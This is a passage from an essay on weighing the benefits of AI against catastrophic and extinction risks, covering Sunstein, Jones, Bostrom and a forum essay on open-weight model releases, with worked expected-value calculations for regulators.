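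Sunstein makes a similar objection himself. He says that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that two standard examples of when to use maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. In both cases, people underestimated what they might lose by being cautious.

A stronger version of the precautionary principle would forbid anything that might cause serious harm. Sunstein rejects it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* because inaction can cause serious harm too, so the principle forbids every option. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* gives AI as an example. Slowing research might help prevent human extinction, delay major improvements in millions of lives, or do both.

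Gardiner counts only realistic threats, to avoid being ruled by far-fetched scenarios. That seems sensible, but any fixed cut-off ignores small risks that can add up to a large one, just as the road agency ignored savings of 30 seconds. If a regulator ignores every risk below 1 in 100,000, it will count the risk as zero when it approves 1,000 models that each have a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a COVID-scale disaster. Together, those models create a risk of about 1 in 1,000 and an expected loss of $16 billion.

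A better reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities is that people can't estimate them well enough to tell whether a decision raises or lowers them. If releasing a model has a 1 in 1 billion chance of leading to extinction, it may also have a 1 in 1 billion chance of preventing it, perhaps by helping researchers stop a future pandemic. Without evidence that one is more likely, neither should determine whether to release the model.

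### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Benefits can have a fat tail too. The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Summers) compared enormous gains with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as

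growth rate / extinction risk > value of a year of life / a year's consumption

The left side is 10. The right side is the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. Jones assumes this is initially 6, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the right side rises until it reaches 10.

How long society should use AI depends on its risk aversion. With fairly low risk aversion (logarithmic utility), it should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, but there would be a 33 percent chance that everyone had died. With higher risk aversion (a utility function of −1/C, plus a constant for the value of being alive), it should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption would have risen by 57 percent and the risk would have been 4.4 percent. This modest change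 in assumed preferences changes the acceptable risk of extinction more than sevenfold.

The result also changes if AI helps people live longer. Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, and extinction also takes away years of life. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and AI would raise this to 80. If they care only about how long they live, they should accept up to a 50 percent chance that AI kills them immediately.

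The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If advanced AI let everyone keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live for about 1,400 years. For people who would otherwise live 40 more years, developing it would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing them was below 97 percent. Bostrom compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

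Bostrom thinks delay is sometimes justified, because waiting can make AI safer. Roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived for centuries, a one-year delay has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a three-month delay by about 0.2 points. He thinks the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully, when safety researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

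These figures count only people who are alive now. In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His methods can therefore justify either hurrying or waiting longer than humans have existed, depending on whether people whom extinction would prevent from being born count as having lost something.

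Neither calculation applies directly to an ordinary release. Postponing a new chatbot by three months doesn't postpone a cure for aging by three months, since other companies and researchers carry on. But even a small effect could matter. About 170,000 people die each day. If a delay set medical progress back by one day, and that progress would have saved 1 percent of them, 1,700 more people would die. Valued at $10 million per life, that loss is $17 billion, almost four times the $4.6 billion estimate of what US users would lose. Nobody knows how much, if at all, delaying one model would set medicine back.

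In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considered spending money on safety instead of stopping AI development. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income for the average American. Jones found that under most assumptions it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if people cared nothing about future generations.

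Jones's conclusion depends on how effectively the money reduces the risk, so a $4.6 billion delay isn't necessarily worthwhile just because it costs far less than one percent of US GDP, about $300 billion. Unlike a delay, spending on safety research lets users keep their models. A developer that wants to reduce extinction risk should therefore compare a delay with what the same $4.6 billion would achieve elsewhere.

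### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* applies such reasoning to the release of open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. In most years nobody would die, but the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 would rise by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people by the essay's count, so a rise of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest of the 100,000 would have to come from a larger rise or from deadlier outbreaks.

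The essay puts the expected damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and argues that the ordinary benefits of openness are probably smaller. The evidence supports this, since Nagle and Yue estimate the possible savings from open models at only $24.8 billion a year, though they left out research and other uses. A hosted version of the same model would also provide most of its everyday benefits, so only the remainder counts in favor of openness.

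The essay nevertheless concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and argues that open weights would lower it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Its guess is that without open models, AI would kill an average of 20 percent of humanity. Lowering that figure to 19.9988 percent would be enough to save 100,000 lives.

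No one could measure a change that small, and it's unclear whether it would be an increase or a decrease. One commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models because smaller ones met their needs. Another pointed out that open weights give advanced AI to more governments and groups, including ones that couldn't build it themselves. If these effects raised the expected toll to 20.0012 percent, openness would cause 200,000 deaths a year instead of none.

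The essay's author wouldn't campaign for such releases, because the deaths are more certain than the benefits, and would probably oppose open weights for models that could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and operate independently. The author also notes that open weights would matter less for safety if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to their closed models. Such access would provide much of the hoped-for benefit without the expected deaths.

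### When benefits can go unmeasured

A regulator doesn't always need to measure benefits. If it knew that a three-month delay would cut the chance of a COVID-scale disaster by 1 percentage point, the delay would save an expected $161 billion. That is more than three times what all AI tools are worth to US consumers over three months, so a better survey of one model's users would be unnecessary. The regulator would only have to check that the delay wouldn't hold up something much more valuable, such as a new treatment.

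If the likely cut is closer to 0.01 points, the expected saving is $1.6 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if users lose $458 million, but not if they lose $4.6 billion. Risk aversion would raise the saving by less than a tenth, and not knowing the probability would be a reason to consider a wider range of savings. Neither would help the regulator determine which estimate of the users' loss is right.

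Analysts can also add extra caution to the same calculation several times. Suppose the best estimate of a model's expected harm is $1 billion and its benefits are $4.6 billion. One analyst uses a probability ten times higher to be safe, another multiplies the loss by ten because it would be catastrophic, and a third leaves out the benefits because they are too speculative. The final report then compares $100 billion in harm with no benefits. If the loss would destroy 90 percent of people's consumption, multiplying it by ten is correct, and the resulting $10 billion in weighted harm is enough to reject the release. If the loss would be closer to the cost of COVID-19, the right multiplier is about 1.1, and the weighted harm of about $1.1 billion is well below the benefits, so the release passes.
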